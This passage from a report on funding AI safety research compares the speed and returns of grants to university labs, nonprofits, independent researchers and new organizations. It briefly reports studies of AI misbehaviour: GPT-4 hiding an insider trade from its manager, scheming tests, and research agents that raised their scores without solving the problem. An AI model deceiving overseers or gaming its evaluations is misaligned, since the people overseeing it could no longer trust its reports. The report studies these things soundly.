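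| Step | University lab | Established nonprofit | Independent researcher | New organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding someone | A willing professor | A willing manager | Often the applicant | Founders |
| Funder's decision | Standard | Quicker for a known group | Often quickest | Slower, with more checks |
| Contract and payment | Often slow | Usually quick | Quick, or through a sponsor | Often through a sponsor at first |
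| Legal setup | None | None | None, or a sponsor agreement | Needed, unless a sponsor hosts the team |
| Hiring | None if students are free | None if staff are free | None | Needed beyond the founders |
| Computing power | Often in place | Often in place | Needed for most experiments | Needed for most experiments |

Several of these steps can overlap. Founders can register a nonprofit, apply for computing power and interview candidates while a funder considers their proposal. If registration takes two months, the computing application three, interviews three and the funder's decision two, a team that does everything at once is ready in three months instead of ten, though it has wasted a lot of effort if the funder declines. Other steps have to happen in order. Few people will leave a job before the money is certain, and the funder can't pay until the contract is in place.

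Finding someone is the least predictable step. It takes a funder no time when a good researcher applies unprompted, but Coefficient Giving receives no promising applications for most of the work it wants to fund. Would-be founders are easier to find. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week program for them that filled 30 places in five days and turned some applicants away. Nobody knows yet how many of the 30 will start an organization, or whether any will choose a problem that a funder considers neglected.

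### How quickly funders decide

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to answer a 300-word expression of interest within two weeks and to decide roughly two months after receiving a full proposal. An applicant who took two weeks to write the proposal would wait about three months in total. The funder hoped to move faster on some grants for expenses such as API fees, and planned more checks on new organizations. Every grant also had to pass a legal review before payment. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for AI policy work, has a similar target of eight weeks for a final decision.

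Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for founders gives no specific timelines. Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly after a short pitch meeting and pay soon afterward, and it may send especially strong candidates straight to that meeting. But it doesn't expect to answer every submission, and it warns that money can take longer to reach for-profit companies and people outside the United States. Some teams move very fast, such as Resolution, which went from founding to its $160 million grant in about two months in mid-2026.

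The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by its outgoing chair. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, and the chair acknowledged that a small number of applicants had waited a very long time. Applications had risen from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, while most fund managers spent only 3 to 10 hours a week on fund work.

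Some applicants report waiting much longer than the median. One reported waiting about ten weeks for a rejection without feedback. EA Funds, which housed the fund, told another to expect an answer by a November deadline and wrote at the end of January that it was interested. People who have waited a long time are more likely to post about it, so these cases are weak evidence of the typical wait. But because some waits are this long, a researcher with rent to pay can't plan around the median.

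Grantmaking pauses can also delay applicants. EA Funds would not process requests that arrived after May 9, 2025 until at least August 1, according to *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June–31 July*, so a request sent on May 10 had to wait nearly 12 weeks for processing to begin. EA Funds has not yet published decision times for its new Transformative AI Fund and expects slower responses in the fund's first months.

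Manifund is the fastest funder in this group. When necessary, it can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. That doesn't include the time a researcher needs to find and convince a regrantor. Manifund notes that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund move more slowly but have far more money.

Funders that work in rounds add another wait. One group that applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported about five months between its application and a $90,000 grant, compared with two to three months in earlier years. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share applications and evaluators, allowed two months between the deadline and the recommendations in its first round. It plans a round roughly every three months, according to *Closing the LTFF*, so an applicant who just misses a deadline could wait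 about five months for a recommendation. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* puts the average wait for charitable grants at six months or more, but it gives no source and advertises a quicker alternative.

Government programs are usually slower than private funders. The Alignment Project opened at the end of July 2025, and the UK government announced its first 60 awards in February 2026, nearly seven months later. The US National Science Foundation has long aimed to give applicants an answer within six months.

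### The university calendar

A professor who wants a new PhD student has to work around the admissions calendar. Most US programs take applications around December, applicants usually have until April 15 to accept an offer, and students start in August or September. A grant that arrives in March might still pay for a student who starts six months later. If it arrives in May, after the April deadline, the wait is about 16 months.

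The new student then spends much of the first year or two on courses. A PhD typically takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain. Students can publish long before they graduate, but a beginner is a poor choice for a funder who needs a quick answer. Postdocs can start at any time of year, though the university has to advertise the job and may have to wait for a visa.

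Contracts also cause delays. The university's research office has to approve the budget and agree on terms for publication, intellectual property and overhead. Then it has to open an account the lab can spend from. This often takes weeks, and a dispute over the terms can stretch it to months. Money that the university can treat as a gift usually reaches the lab sooner, but the funder has less control over how the lab spends it.

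A professor who already has students can avoid most of this delay. A student whose project is ending can switch to the new problem as soon as the funder approves the grant, because the university already pays that student. Many universities also let a lab start spending before the contract is final, provided the department agrees to cover the cost if the grant falls through.

Projects that are already under way can produce results within months. In January 2024, Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, used his Manifund budget to give $190,000 to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. The money paid consultants to help write 3,600 questions that test whether AI models have dangerous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. The project's paper appeared in March 2024, so much of the work must have begun before the grant. Hendrycks was one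 of the paper's authors, so he did not need to find or vet a team.

### Two new organizations

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, launched in May 2023 with eight people. It raised about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund's regrantors added $335,000 between August and December. In November 2023, less than six months after the launch, three of its researchers published a widely cited demonstration of deception. They had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company. The model traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager.

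Some of Apollo's research began before the organization was founded. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, two of its early staff members, had published work on finding meaningful features inside neural networks in December 2022, while at the AI company Conjecture. The deception study was newer work, but it needed only three authors and paid access to GPT-4, so an established nonprofit that hired the same people might have produced it just as quickly. Apollo's better-known tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal against its developers' wishes, came out in December 2024, 19 months after the launch. By then Apollo had a larger team with more than a year's experience of building such tests.

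Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its founders received their first $143,000 in August 2023 from four Manifund regrantors. About six months later, in February 2024, Timaeus researchers and academic colleagues published evidence that small language models learn in distinct stages.

Much of the groundwork came before the grant. According to Richardson in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, the founders had already run a 2023 summit on the mathematics behind their approach and published a research proposal with a six-month plan. The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored one of them, Jesse Hoogland, so he could judge the team without a long investigation. The mathematics was decades old, and several of the paper's authors worked at the University of Melbourne. The grant gave the team time to test the idea and helped it build an organization, which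 held its first conference in November 2023.

Hoogland says the first grant let the team start months earlier. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks the founders would probably have found other funding anyway.

Apollo and Timaeus make new organizations look faster than they usually are. Manifund chose both as examples of its best grants while it was raising money, and there is no comparable list of groups that started in 2023 and never published anything useful. Both groups' founders also arrived with their own idea, whereas a funder who starts with only a gap needs additional time to find a founder.

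Publication dates also don't measure how valuable a result is. Apollo's first demonstration took less than six months and its scheming tests took 19, but a funder might reasonably have preferred to wait for the tests. Richardson judged the Timaeus grant by whether the team found out if the approach was worth pursuing, which it could do without producing an important paper.

### Adding up the steps

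The table gives rough estimates for a private funder that decides within three months. It assumes six months of research on every route, which is probably too short for a new PhD student. The estimates for a new organization that has no founder yet include 6 to 12 months to find one.

| Starting point | Months before research begins | Months to a first paper |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher with a proposal | 1–3 | 7–9 |
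| Established nonprofit with free staff | 2–4 | 8–10 |
| University lab with free students | 2–6 | 8–12 |
| New organization with a founding team | 3–6 | 9–12 |
| Established nonprofit that has to hire | 5–10 | 11–16 |
| University lab that needs a new PhD student | 7–19 | 13–25 |
| New organization that needs a founder | 9–18 | 15–24 |

The time to first results depends less on the route than on whether people are available to do the work. A university lab with available students will probably produce results sooner than an established nonprofit that has to hire, even though universities have a reputation for being slow. Available staff may be hard to find, however. A nonprofit that moves two researchers to a new problem has to stop or delay their current work.

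### What delay costs

Delay does more harm when AI is advancing quickly, because a result is useful only while people can still act on it. By the time a safer training method is ready, developers may have switched to a kind of model it doesn't work for, or deployed the systems it could have improved.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each year there is a probability *p* that a result becomes too late to be useful. A delay of *t* years then leaves this share of its expected value:

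Share remaining = (1 − *p*)^*t*

If a nonprofit can produce a paper in 9 months and a university lab that needs a new student takes 19, the lab's paper arrives 10 months later. If *p* is 10%, that delay reduces the paper's value by about 8%, so it would need to be about 9% better to make up for the wait. If *p* is 50%, the delay reduces its value by 44%, and it would need to be 78% better. Two funders who agree about both teams could therefore choose differently because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

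AI agents also change the comparison, since they speed up research much more than admissions or contracts. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents made large gains on their problem within five days. If agents cut the six months of research to one, the nonprofit's paper would take 4 months and the university's 14. The university would then take three and a half times as long as the nonprofit, up from about twice as long.

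Faster research can also be a reason to wait. If AI agents will be able to finish a project in a week next year, rushing to fund people to do it now only gets the results sooner. This argument is strongest for experiments that a computer can score automatically and much weaker for vague problems that someone still has to turn into a research question.

A funder that waits can also lose the researcher. EA Funds points out that applicants who can't get money in time may start a PhD or take a secure job instead. It also cites the writer Nan Ransohoff's argument that the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether the field has enough organizations to use the money it expects from newly wealthy AI company employees. EA Funds was raising money for early grants when it made this case, but an organization that needs 18 months to find a founder and start work will still miss that window entirely.

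## What does university funding return besides papers?

Funding a slow university lab can still be a good use of money if the grant produces more than papers. Supporters of academic grants say that students learn research skills they can use anywhere in the field, and that other scientists and governments more readily take a subject seriously when universities teach and publish on it. Funders gave both reasons for the first large academic grants in AI safety, when they cared more about building a field than about any one result.

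### How training and legitimacy are supposed to work

A PhD is an apprenticeship in which the student usually starts on a problem the professor suggests, learns to run experiments and write papers, and by the end can choose problems and plan projects alone. Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that students are on their way to leading research once their own judgment starts to differ from their advisor's. He also thinks where they study matters enormously. Professors in top departments have ten or more years of research experience and are comparable to senior team leads at the best companies, but a student surrounded by mediocre researchers learns much less.

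A new subject gains legitimacy mostly through the careers of the people who study it. When a leading conference accepts a paper on the subject, the student who wrote it can use it to get a job. If a university hires that student, the new professor can teach a course, supervise more students, review papers and advise government funding agencies. A professor with tenure can also defend an unfashionable subject for decades. Peer review brings in critics who don't share the funder's worries, though they may reject a paper because its subject is unfamiliar.

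Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) explains that the center sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences because he wanted its approach to become normal in AI research rather than stay within a small community of safety researchers.

### The 2015 grants round

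The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran the first grants competition that explicitly sought mainstream academic work on AI safety. Elon Musk donated $10 million, and FLI planned to award about $6 million of it in 2015. Nearly 300 applicants responded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff saw good proposals that FLI could not afford to fund. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists a total of $6.5 million for 37 researchers.

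The winners studied subjects as different as learning human preferences from behavior and keeping autonomous weapons under human control. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading universities withdrew. GiveWell suggests this may partly explain why deep learning was underrepresented. Deep learning now underlies nearly all advanced AI, so the round probably missed some of the researchers who were most important to fund.

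A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organized or took part in. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the round and later joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed promising enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding, and unlikely to have happened without the round. Eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and they might well have done similar work anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these judgments because he had not studied the projects in depth.

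Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Grants that small could draw a professor's attention to the subject but could not train many people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had even less money for its second round, awarding $2 million of the $47 million that 181 teams requested, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

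### The center at Berkeley

*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) describes a much larger grant, $5,555,550 over five years, to launch CHAI under one professor, Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy hoped the center would help researchers learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, and would make the subject an established part of machine learning. Russell did not plan to announce such a center without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. The grant is therefore more likely to have caused something new than most of the 2015 awards are.

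Two more grants followed. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) lists $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists $11,955,246 over five years, partly to expand student training. The three grants total $17.7 million.

By April 2022, CHAI had nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 PhD students. Its researchers published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counts another 32 papers by student researchers in the year to April 2023, or a little more than one per student if there were still about 25 students.

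CHAI's *Our People* lists 15 alumni who were PhD students there.

| Where they went | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofits | 5 | Gleave at FAR.AI, Dan Hendrycks at CAIS |
| Large AI companies | 5 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta |
| Professorships | 3 | MIT, Princeton, Stanford |
| Elsewhere | 2 | A self-driving car company, a smaller AI firm |

The list is short and incomplete. It leaves out Andrea Bajcsy, for example, a Carnegie Mellon professor whom Russell lists among the center's recent graduates. It also includes Dorsa Sadigh, now at Stanford, who started her PhD four years before the center existed. Berkeley attracts very strong students, and many of them would have had successful careers without CHAI. The grants are more likely to have changed what they worked on.

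CHAI also gained some standing with governments. In October 2022 it held its first government-funded workshop, with NSF money and 51 attendees. In the first five months of 2023, Russell met officials at 10 Downing Street, staff of several US senators and a government minister in Singapore. These meetings are evidence of access, but influence is harder to measure. Russell's textbook had given him much of that standing before any of the grants, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made governments much more interested in hearing from AI experts.

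### PhD fellowships

A fellowship pays for a particular student, who then depends less on a professor's grants and is freer to choose a subject. Open Philanthropy supported five classes of fellows from 2018 to 2022 (Good Ventures, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, 2018; Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*, 2022).

| Class | Fellows | Approximate support over five years |
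|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,135,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 |
| Sum | 40 | $8,600,000 |

The average is $215,000 per fellow, slightly less than the $230,000 that one year of a nonprofit researcher's work costs a funder in the earlier example. The full cost was somewhat higher, because FLI paid half the cost of five of the 2022 fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) reports 397 applicants for four places, although it profiles five people.

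The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 fellows, some of whom were also Open Philanthropy fellows. The program covers tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. FLI accepted no applications in fall 2026 and is reconsidering the program's direction.

The fellows' later careers vary widely. Zhijing Jin became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and has a lab that publishes on AI safety. Collin Burns went to OpenAI and led the 2023 research that introduced weak-to-strong generalization, the problem Wen and colleagues later gave to their agents. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which builds large language models.

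### Did grants make safety a normal subject?

AI safety is now a routine topic at the main machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, although the 2026 count covers only two of the three conferences. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

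Other counts differ because they use other definitions of safety. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, uses a very broad definition and finds about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. Annual output roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research. The data end just before the steepest growth at the conferences.

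Funders can claim direct credit for a small part of that growth. The conference study also searched the papers for links to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. It found links in 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers it could check in 2026, so linked papers account for about 15% of the increase (145 of 945). Across all years, researchers acknowledged Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and FLI in 8. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links to organizations, too few to change these results much.

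The other 85% is hard to interpret. If grants made safety respectable, many researchers would take it up without a grant, and their papers would look the same as those by people who had never heard of CHAI. The timing suggests that grants were not the main cause. There were only 48 safety papers in 2022, seven years after the FLI round, and the sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT gave researchers a reason to worry and a system to study. Earlier grants may still have made the response larger by producing methods that newcomers could use and professors they could learn from. Tracing who trained the new authors and whose papers they cite would help separate these explanations.

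There is some evidence that academics can influence public funding. NSF's program director contacted Russell partly because of an open letter from FLI, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy came to think that professors like him had more influence on such calls than it had expected. It wasn't sure that the 2015 grants played any part in NSF contacting Russell, since the letter came before them.

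A funder today gets less legitimacy from an academic grant than Open Philanthropy did in 2016, because AI safety no longer needs an introduction. Particular problems within the field might still need one, such as AI control, on which the conference study found only nine papers in eight years.

### Would the professor have done the work anyway?

After the 2015 round, Open Philanthropy became more concerned about proposals that are labeled as safety work but continue research the professor had already planned. Such labels are easy to apply because many standard topics, such as making image classifiers harder to fool, have some connection to safety. The professor may sincerely believe in the connection, but the funder still gets little for its money if the lab would have written the same papers with someone else's grant.

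The cost depends on how much of the work is new. In the earlier example, a PhD student costs a funder $88,000 a year. If 40% of the funded work would have happened anyway, each additional year of work costs $147,000. The relabeled share would have to reach 62% before that cost exceeded the $230,000 for a nonprofit researcher whose work was all new. This comparison assumes that the student gets as much done as the nonprofit researcher. If the student gets half as much done, the threshold falls to about 23%.

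A funder can reduce relabeling by checking a lab's recent papers, asking what the lab will stop doing if it wins the grant, or paying only for a new student whose thesis will address the gap. Some relabeling may be worth tolerating, since a professor who calls robustness work "safety" may then teach the subject and attract students who care about it. That benefit was larger when few professors would use the word.

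### Do students avoid neglected problems?

Students need publications to graduate and find jobs, so they have good reason to choose subjects that reviewers already recognize. The conference data are consistent with this. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability and 457 on training methods for alignment, but only five are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Part of the gap arises because a lot of safety research appears only in reports, blog posts and preprints, which the conference data leave out, but a student who must impress a hiring committee can't rely on those.

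Fellowships do little to correct this. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) lists students whose interests ranged from the social effects of algorithms to scaling neural networks toward trillions of parameters. This freedom may suit a funder building a field, but one with a specific gap to fill would do better to pay a lab to work on it.

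Funders can also make a neglected problem easier to publish on. The 2015 round supported a 2016 workshop at a major machine learning conference, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field. A shared test or dataset can have a similar effect, because it gives students a result to improve on and reviewers a way to judge their work. For a problem too vague to measure, a nonprofit that doesn't care about conference papers may be the better choice.

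### What if graduates join AI companies?

A third of the alumni on CHAI's list went to large AI companies. FLI regards this as a serious loss. Its fellows must agree to give half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing the fellowship, they join a company that is racing to build AI with general human-level or greater abilities and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the rule, and applies it even to their safety teams, because it thinks joining such a company does more harm than good.

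Many other funders and researchers disagree, because a safety team inside a company can test methods on the largest models and get them into products. At least two of the five CHAI alumni at companies, Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind and Sam Toyer at OpenAI, joined safety teams. Whether a funder counts them as successes depends more on its view of the companies than on anything about PhDs.

The other alumni matter more for comparing new organizations with existing groups. Equal numbers went to safety nonprofits and to large AI companies, and Gleave and Hendrycks each lead one of the nonprofits. A funder who supports only new organizations still depends on universities to train many of the people who found and staff them.

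Fifteen people are too few to estimate a rate, and the data on other training programs are not much better. *Where do AI safety fellows go* follows more than 600 alumni of short fellowships but doesn't establish how many still work on safety one, two or three years later. Without those figures, a funder can't tell whether a PhD keeps people in the field longer than a program of a few months.

### Is a PhD too slow?

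A student who applies in December 2026 will start in the fall of 2027 and probably graduate in 2032 or 2033. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* argues that this is a long time if AI is advancing quickly, and that machine learning employers care more about good work than degrees. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* replies that a student can leave for a more useful job, although doing so may upset the advisor and hurt the safety community. A professor might well stop accepting safety students if they keep leaving.

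Students also do research long before they graduate. The earlier delay formula can show how much this matters. Suppose a student produces nothing in the first year, half as much as an experienced researcher in each of the next two, and an equal amount from then until ten years after graduating. The comparison is with an experienced researcher who starts immediately and works for the same 15 years.

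| Yearly chance that results become too late | Value of the student's work, compared with the experienced researcher's | Share of the student's value from the PhD years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 37% |
| 50% | 31% | 90% |

If AI progress is slow, most of the return comes from the trained graduate. If it is fast, nearly all of the return comes from research done during the PhD, so a funder should prefer students who are already in their third or fourth year. Fast progress also reduces the value of the legitimacy that funding brings, since a course or a new professorship takes years to influence anyone.

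AI agents further weaken the training argument because they can now do much of the work that students traditionally learn from. Wen and colleagues' agents cost $22 an hour, so the $88,000 for a year of a student's time would buy 4,000 agent-hours, enough for five experiments the size of theirs. Agents outperformed human researchers in both that experiment and Chen and colleagues' experiments, so a funder who mainly wants more experiments on a well-defined problem has little reason to pay a beginner to run them.

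In both studies, people still chose the problem and the scoring method, and someone had to notice when Wen's agents raised their scores without solving the problem. People with the judgment to do this are more valuable when one person can direct dozens of agents. A PhD teaches that judgment, but students have usually learned it by running many experiments themselves and getting some wrong. It isn't yet clear whether supervising agents teaches it equally well, or whether AI systems will learn to choose and check research problems before a student who starts in 2027 can graduate.

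## When is a grant to an independent researcher enough?

A funder who can't wait for a student to graduate can pay a researcher directly for a few months of work. The researcher goes without most of what an employer provides, which suits some people and problems much better than others.

### What the grant pays for

The Long-Term Future Fund's reports give the clearest picture of these grants. For two years the fund paid Logan Smith, who works on interpretability, $40,000 every six months, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024) by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The fund has also published a list of borderline applications with fictionalized details, including one for $60,000 for six months of independent research on deception in language models and one for $6,000 for weekend work by someone with a full-time industry job. Some grants pay for study instead of research. *Reflections on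 my 5-month AI alignment upskilling grant* describes one such grant, to a software engineer whose only machine learning experience was half of an online course.

In *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, estimates that self-employed people need 20% to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that estimate, Smith's stipend of $80,000 a year was equivalent to a salary of about $57,000 to $67,000. Grantees can ask for a computing budget or a desk, but they have no colleagues, no manager to tell them when to drop a project, and no promise of money after the grant ends.

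Reporting on these grants is light. One theorist with grants for 2025 and 2026 wrote *Understanding Trust Project Update* mainly because Manifund asked for news. In the 11 months to March 2024, 25 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked it to hide their names, and another 13 asked it to publish nothing about their grants.

Individuals can still get grants now that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has closed. EA Funds accepts their applications to its Transformative AI Fund, which typically makes grants below $150,000. Lightcone Commons also considers individuals, who don't need charitable status, according to *Closing the LTFF*.

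### Why start small?

Some useful projects cost very little. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent GPUs for his first technical safety project, which tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. They generally did not, and Clymer's team published a benchmark that others could use. The project's full cost was higher, since the grant didn't cover anyone's living expenses, but Coefficient Giving's smallest pre-seed grant for a new organization, $200,000, would pay for 133 grants of this size.

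Small grants also let a funder see how someone works. Alexander Turner received three grants totaling $91,500 from 2020 to 2022, about $30,000 each year, and in 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a full year. Habryka, who evaluated the 2023 grant, had never been very excited about Turner's research directions, which included formal theorems about when AI systems seek power. But Turner kept finding more in them than Habryka had expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that proved a grantmaker partly wrong. The earlier grants gave the fund evidence that it could not have found in an application.

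*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (John Wentworth, 2021) argues that independence suits problems that researchers don't yet know how to frame. Such problems need people who aren't committed to an existing group's or senior researcher's approach. It would also be hard to write job descriptions for a team when the main question may change next month. Wentworth expected to earn about $90,000 that year, spent about a day on each grant application and usually had a decision within a month. But he had to write a great deal to explain his ideas to people who thought about the subject differently.

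Wentworth wrote when the fund was complaining that it had too few good projects to support. That soon changed, and the fund's acceptance rate fell from 37% between January 2022 and April 2023 to 19% over the following 11 months.

These grants are also easy to end, because no other staff lose their jobs. Most of the cost of stopping falls on the researcher.

### What is it like to work alone?

*My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes one researcher's experience of a two-month grant. The researcher loved being free to work on whatever seemed most important each day, but found it hard to choose a problem, to know when to abandon it and to take a day off without guilt. Getting a desk in a shared office in the second month helped a lot. After an application for more funding failed, the researcher signed up to deliver food to pay the rent.

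Other people struggle for longer. An experienced machine learning engineer who had led a team worked alone on alignment for a year and a half, helped by a small grant. The engineer missed having colleagues so much that a part-time job in ordinary machine learning looked attractive. Writing about the problem online eventually led to a position. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) describes giving up after four years of trying to enter the field, despite being on good terms with the people in it.

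The theorist who wrote to Manifund had a much better experience. Four people joined the project as mentees in spring 2025, two of them became coauthors of a paper, and the group kept meeting weekly after the program ended. This researcher had two years of funding and enough savings to continue beyond that. An unknown newcomer with a six-month stipend would find it much harder to attract collaborators.

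Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, calls independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of people. He argues that almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk, and that most people get more done in a team. In his experience, independent research also puts off women more than men, though his evidence is only anecdotal. He acknowledged that he wasn't neutral, since he had just started an organization and was urging others to do the same. But the accounts above fit his argument, and a funder who relies on these grants will mostly hear from people who can afford a gap in their income.

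A gap in funding is quite likely. Suppose a researcher on six-month grants has an 80% chance of renewal each time. Two years of work requires three renewals after the first grant, so the chance of no break is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Good work does not fully protect a grantee, because the funder's income can fall. In mid-2023, the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its standard because it was unsure how much money it would have.

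It is harder for outsiders to tell when an independent researcher is getting weak feedback. Independent researchers often publish on forums, where critics can respond quickly but nobody has to read closely. The fund once paid $40,000 for two researchers to work with outside writers to turn forum posts on steering language models into academic papers. It hoped that academic critics would make the work more rigorous. Both papers came out as preprints, but neither had formally appeared at a conference or in a journal when the fund reported on the grant. A university lab would have treated writing the papers as part of the original project.

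### What came of the grants?

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked back at 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
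| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, or 11 of the 17 that Sempere could judge. These are Sempere's opinions after brief online searches, and some of the grants weren't for alignment research, such as those for a YouTube channel and a community center in Moscow. Sempere skipped five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. The six grants with too little information to judge accounted for more than a third of the money. When Sempere followed up on some of the hard-to-trace grants, the grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder learns about a researcher from a small grant only if someone checks what happened.

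Grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better. That is a good reason to fund people with a track record, but many of them built it without pay. A funder who strictly requires a track record will miss researchers who could never afford to work unpaid.

The fund's most prominent success is probably its support for work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a neural network's internal activity into features that people can understand. Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, another grantee, worked on an early paper that used them to find such features in language models. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, considers the research on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and Anthropic among the most meaningful safety advances of 2023. Zhang also believes Anthropic later hired some of the grantees. A senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's work, published around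 the same time, was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but not fully convincing.

Either way, the research direction soon stopped being neglected, without anyone needing to found a new organization. The fund raised its standard for similar interpretability grants because other funders and employers had started supporting this work.

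### MATS as a way into organizations

Unlike a solo grant, MATS gives researchers an experienced mentor, a research manager and the company of other fellows. For the 12-week program in summer 2026, it offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. In a fundraising appeal for MATS, Kidd puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The same money would support an independent researcher for about five months. MATS costs more per month, but beginners may learn more from three months with a mentor than from five months alone.

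MATS reports that about 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% of them co-founded start-ups that are still active. Kidd's version of the start-up figure also includes people who founded teams, so it isn't a count of new research nonprofits. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to found organizations or help build the field.

Many fellows return to independent research first. MATS reports that among scholars who stayed for an extension after the spring 2024 program, a third were doing independent research in December 2024. Another 22% were pursuing a PhD, 17% had not found employment and only 6% worked at technical safety organizations. Three-quarters had published results in some form, so a lack of output probably doesn't explain why so few worked there.

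In a 2025 MATS survey of its alumni, about 64% of the 106 respondents from recent cohorts reported a publication since the program, and about 46% had received further funding. The benefits they named most often were better research skills, a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference, few of which a stipend alone provides.

Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer the survey. MATS is also selective, and about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. Many of those it accepted would have done well without it, and MATS has no comparison group to show how many.

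### From a stipend to Apollo Research

Hobbhahn himself started with an individual grant. The ARM Fund, which some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers set up to focus on AI, includes a nine-month stipend for his independent research in its list of those managers' past grants. He also took part in MATS, and says that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without it. The Long-Term Future Fund had given MATS $316,000 in June 2022, so it supported Apollo's founder both directly and through MATS before Apollo launched.

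Individual grants could have paid for Apollo's insider-trading demonstration. Testing a series of new models for scheming is much harder to run on individual grants, because someone has to maintain the tests and adapt them as models change, and several people need to know how the tests work. If the researchers all had separate six-month stipends, one refused renewal could leave the others with code that none of them understood.

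Apollo also needed to offer jobs. Hobbhahn knew of people at technology companies who were willing to join a safety organization but would not risk independent research, so more individual grants would have done little for them. He thought Apollo's first hiring round attracted enough good candidates to staff a handful of new organizations.

### Which gaps suit this route?

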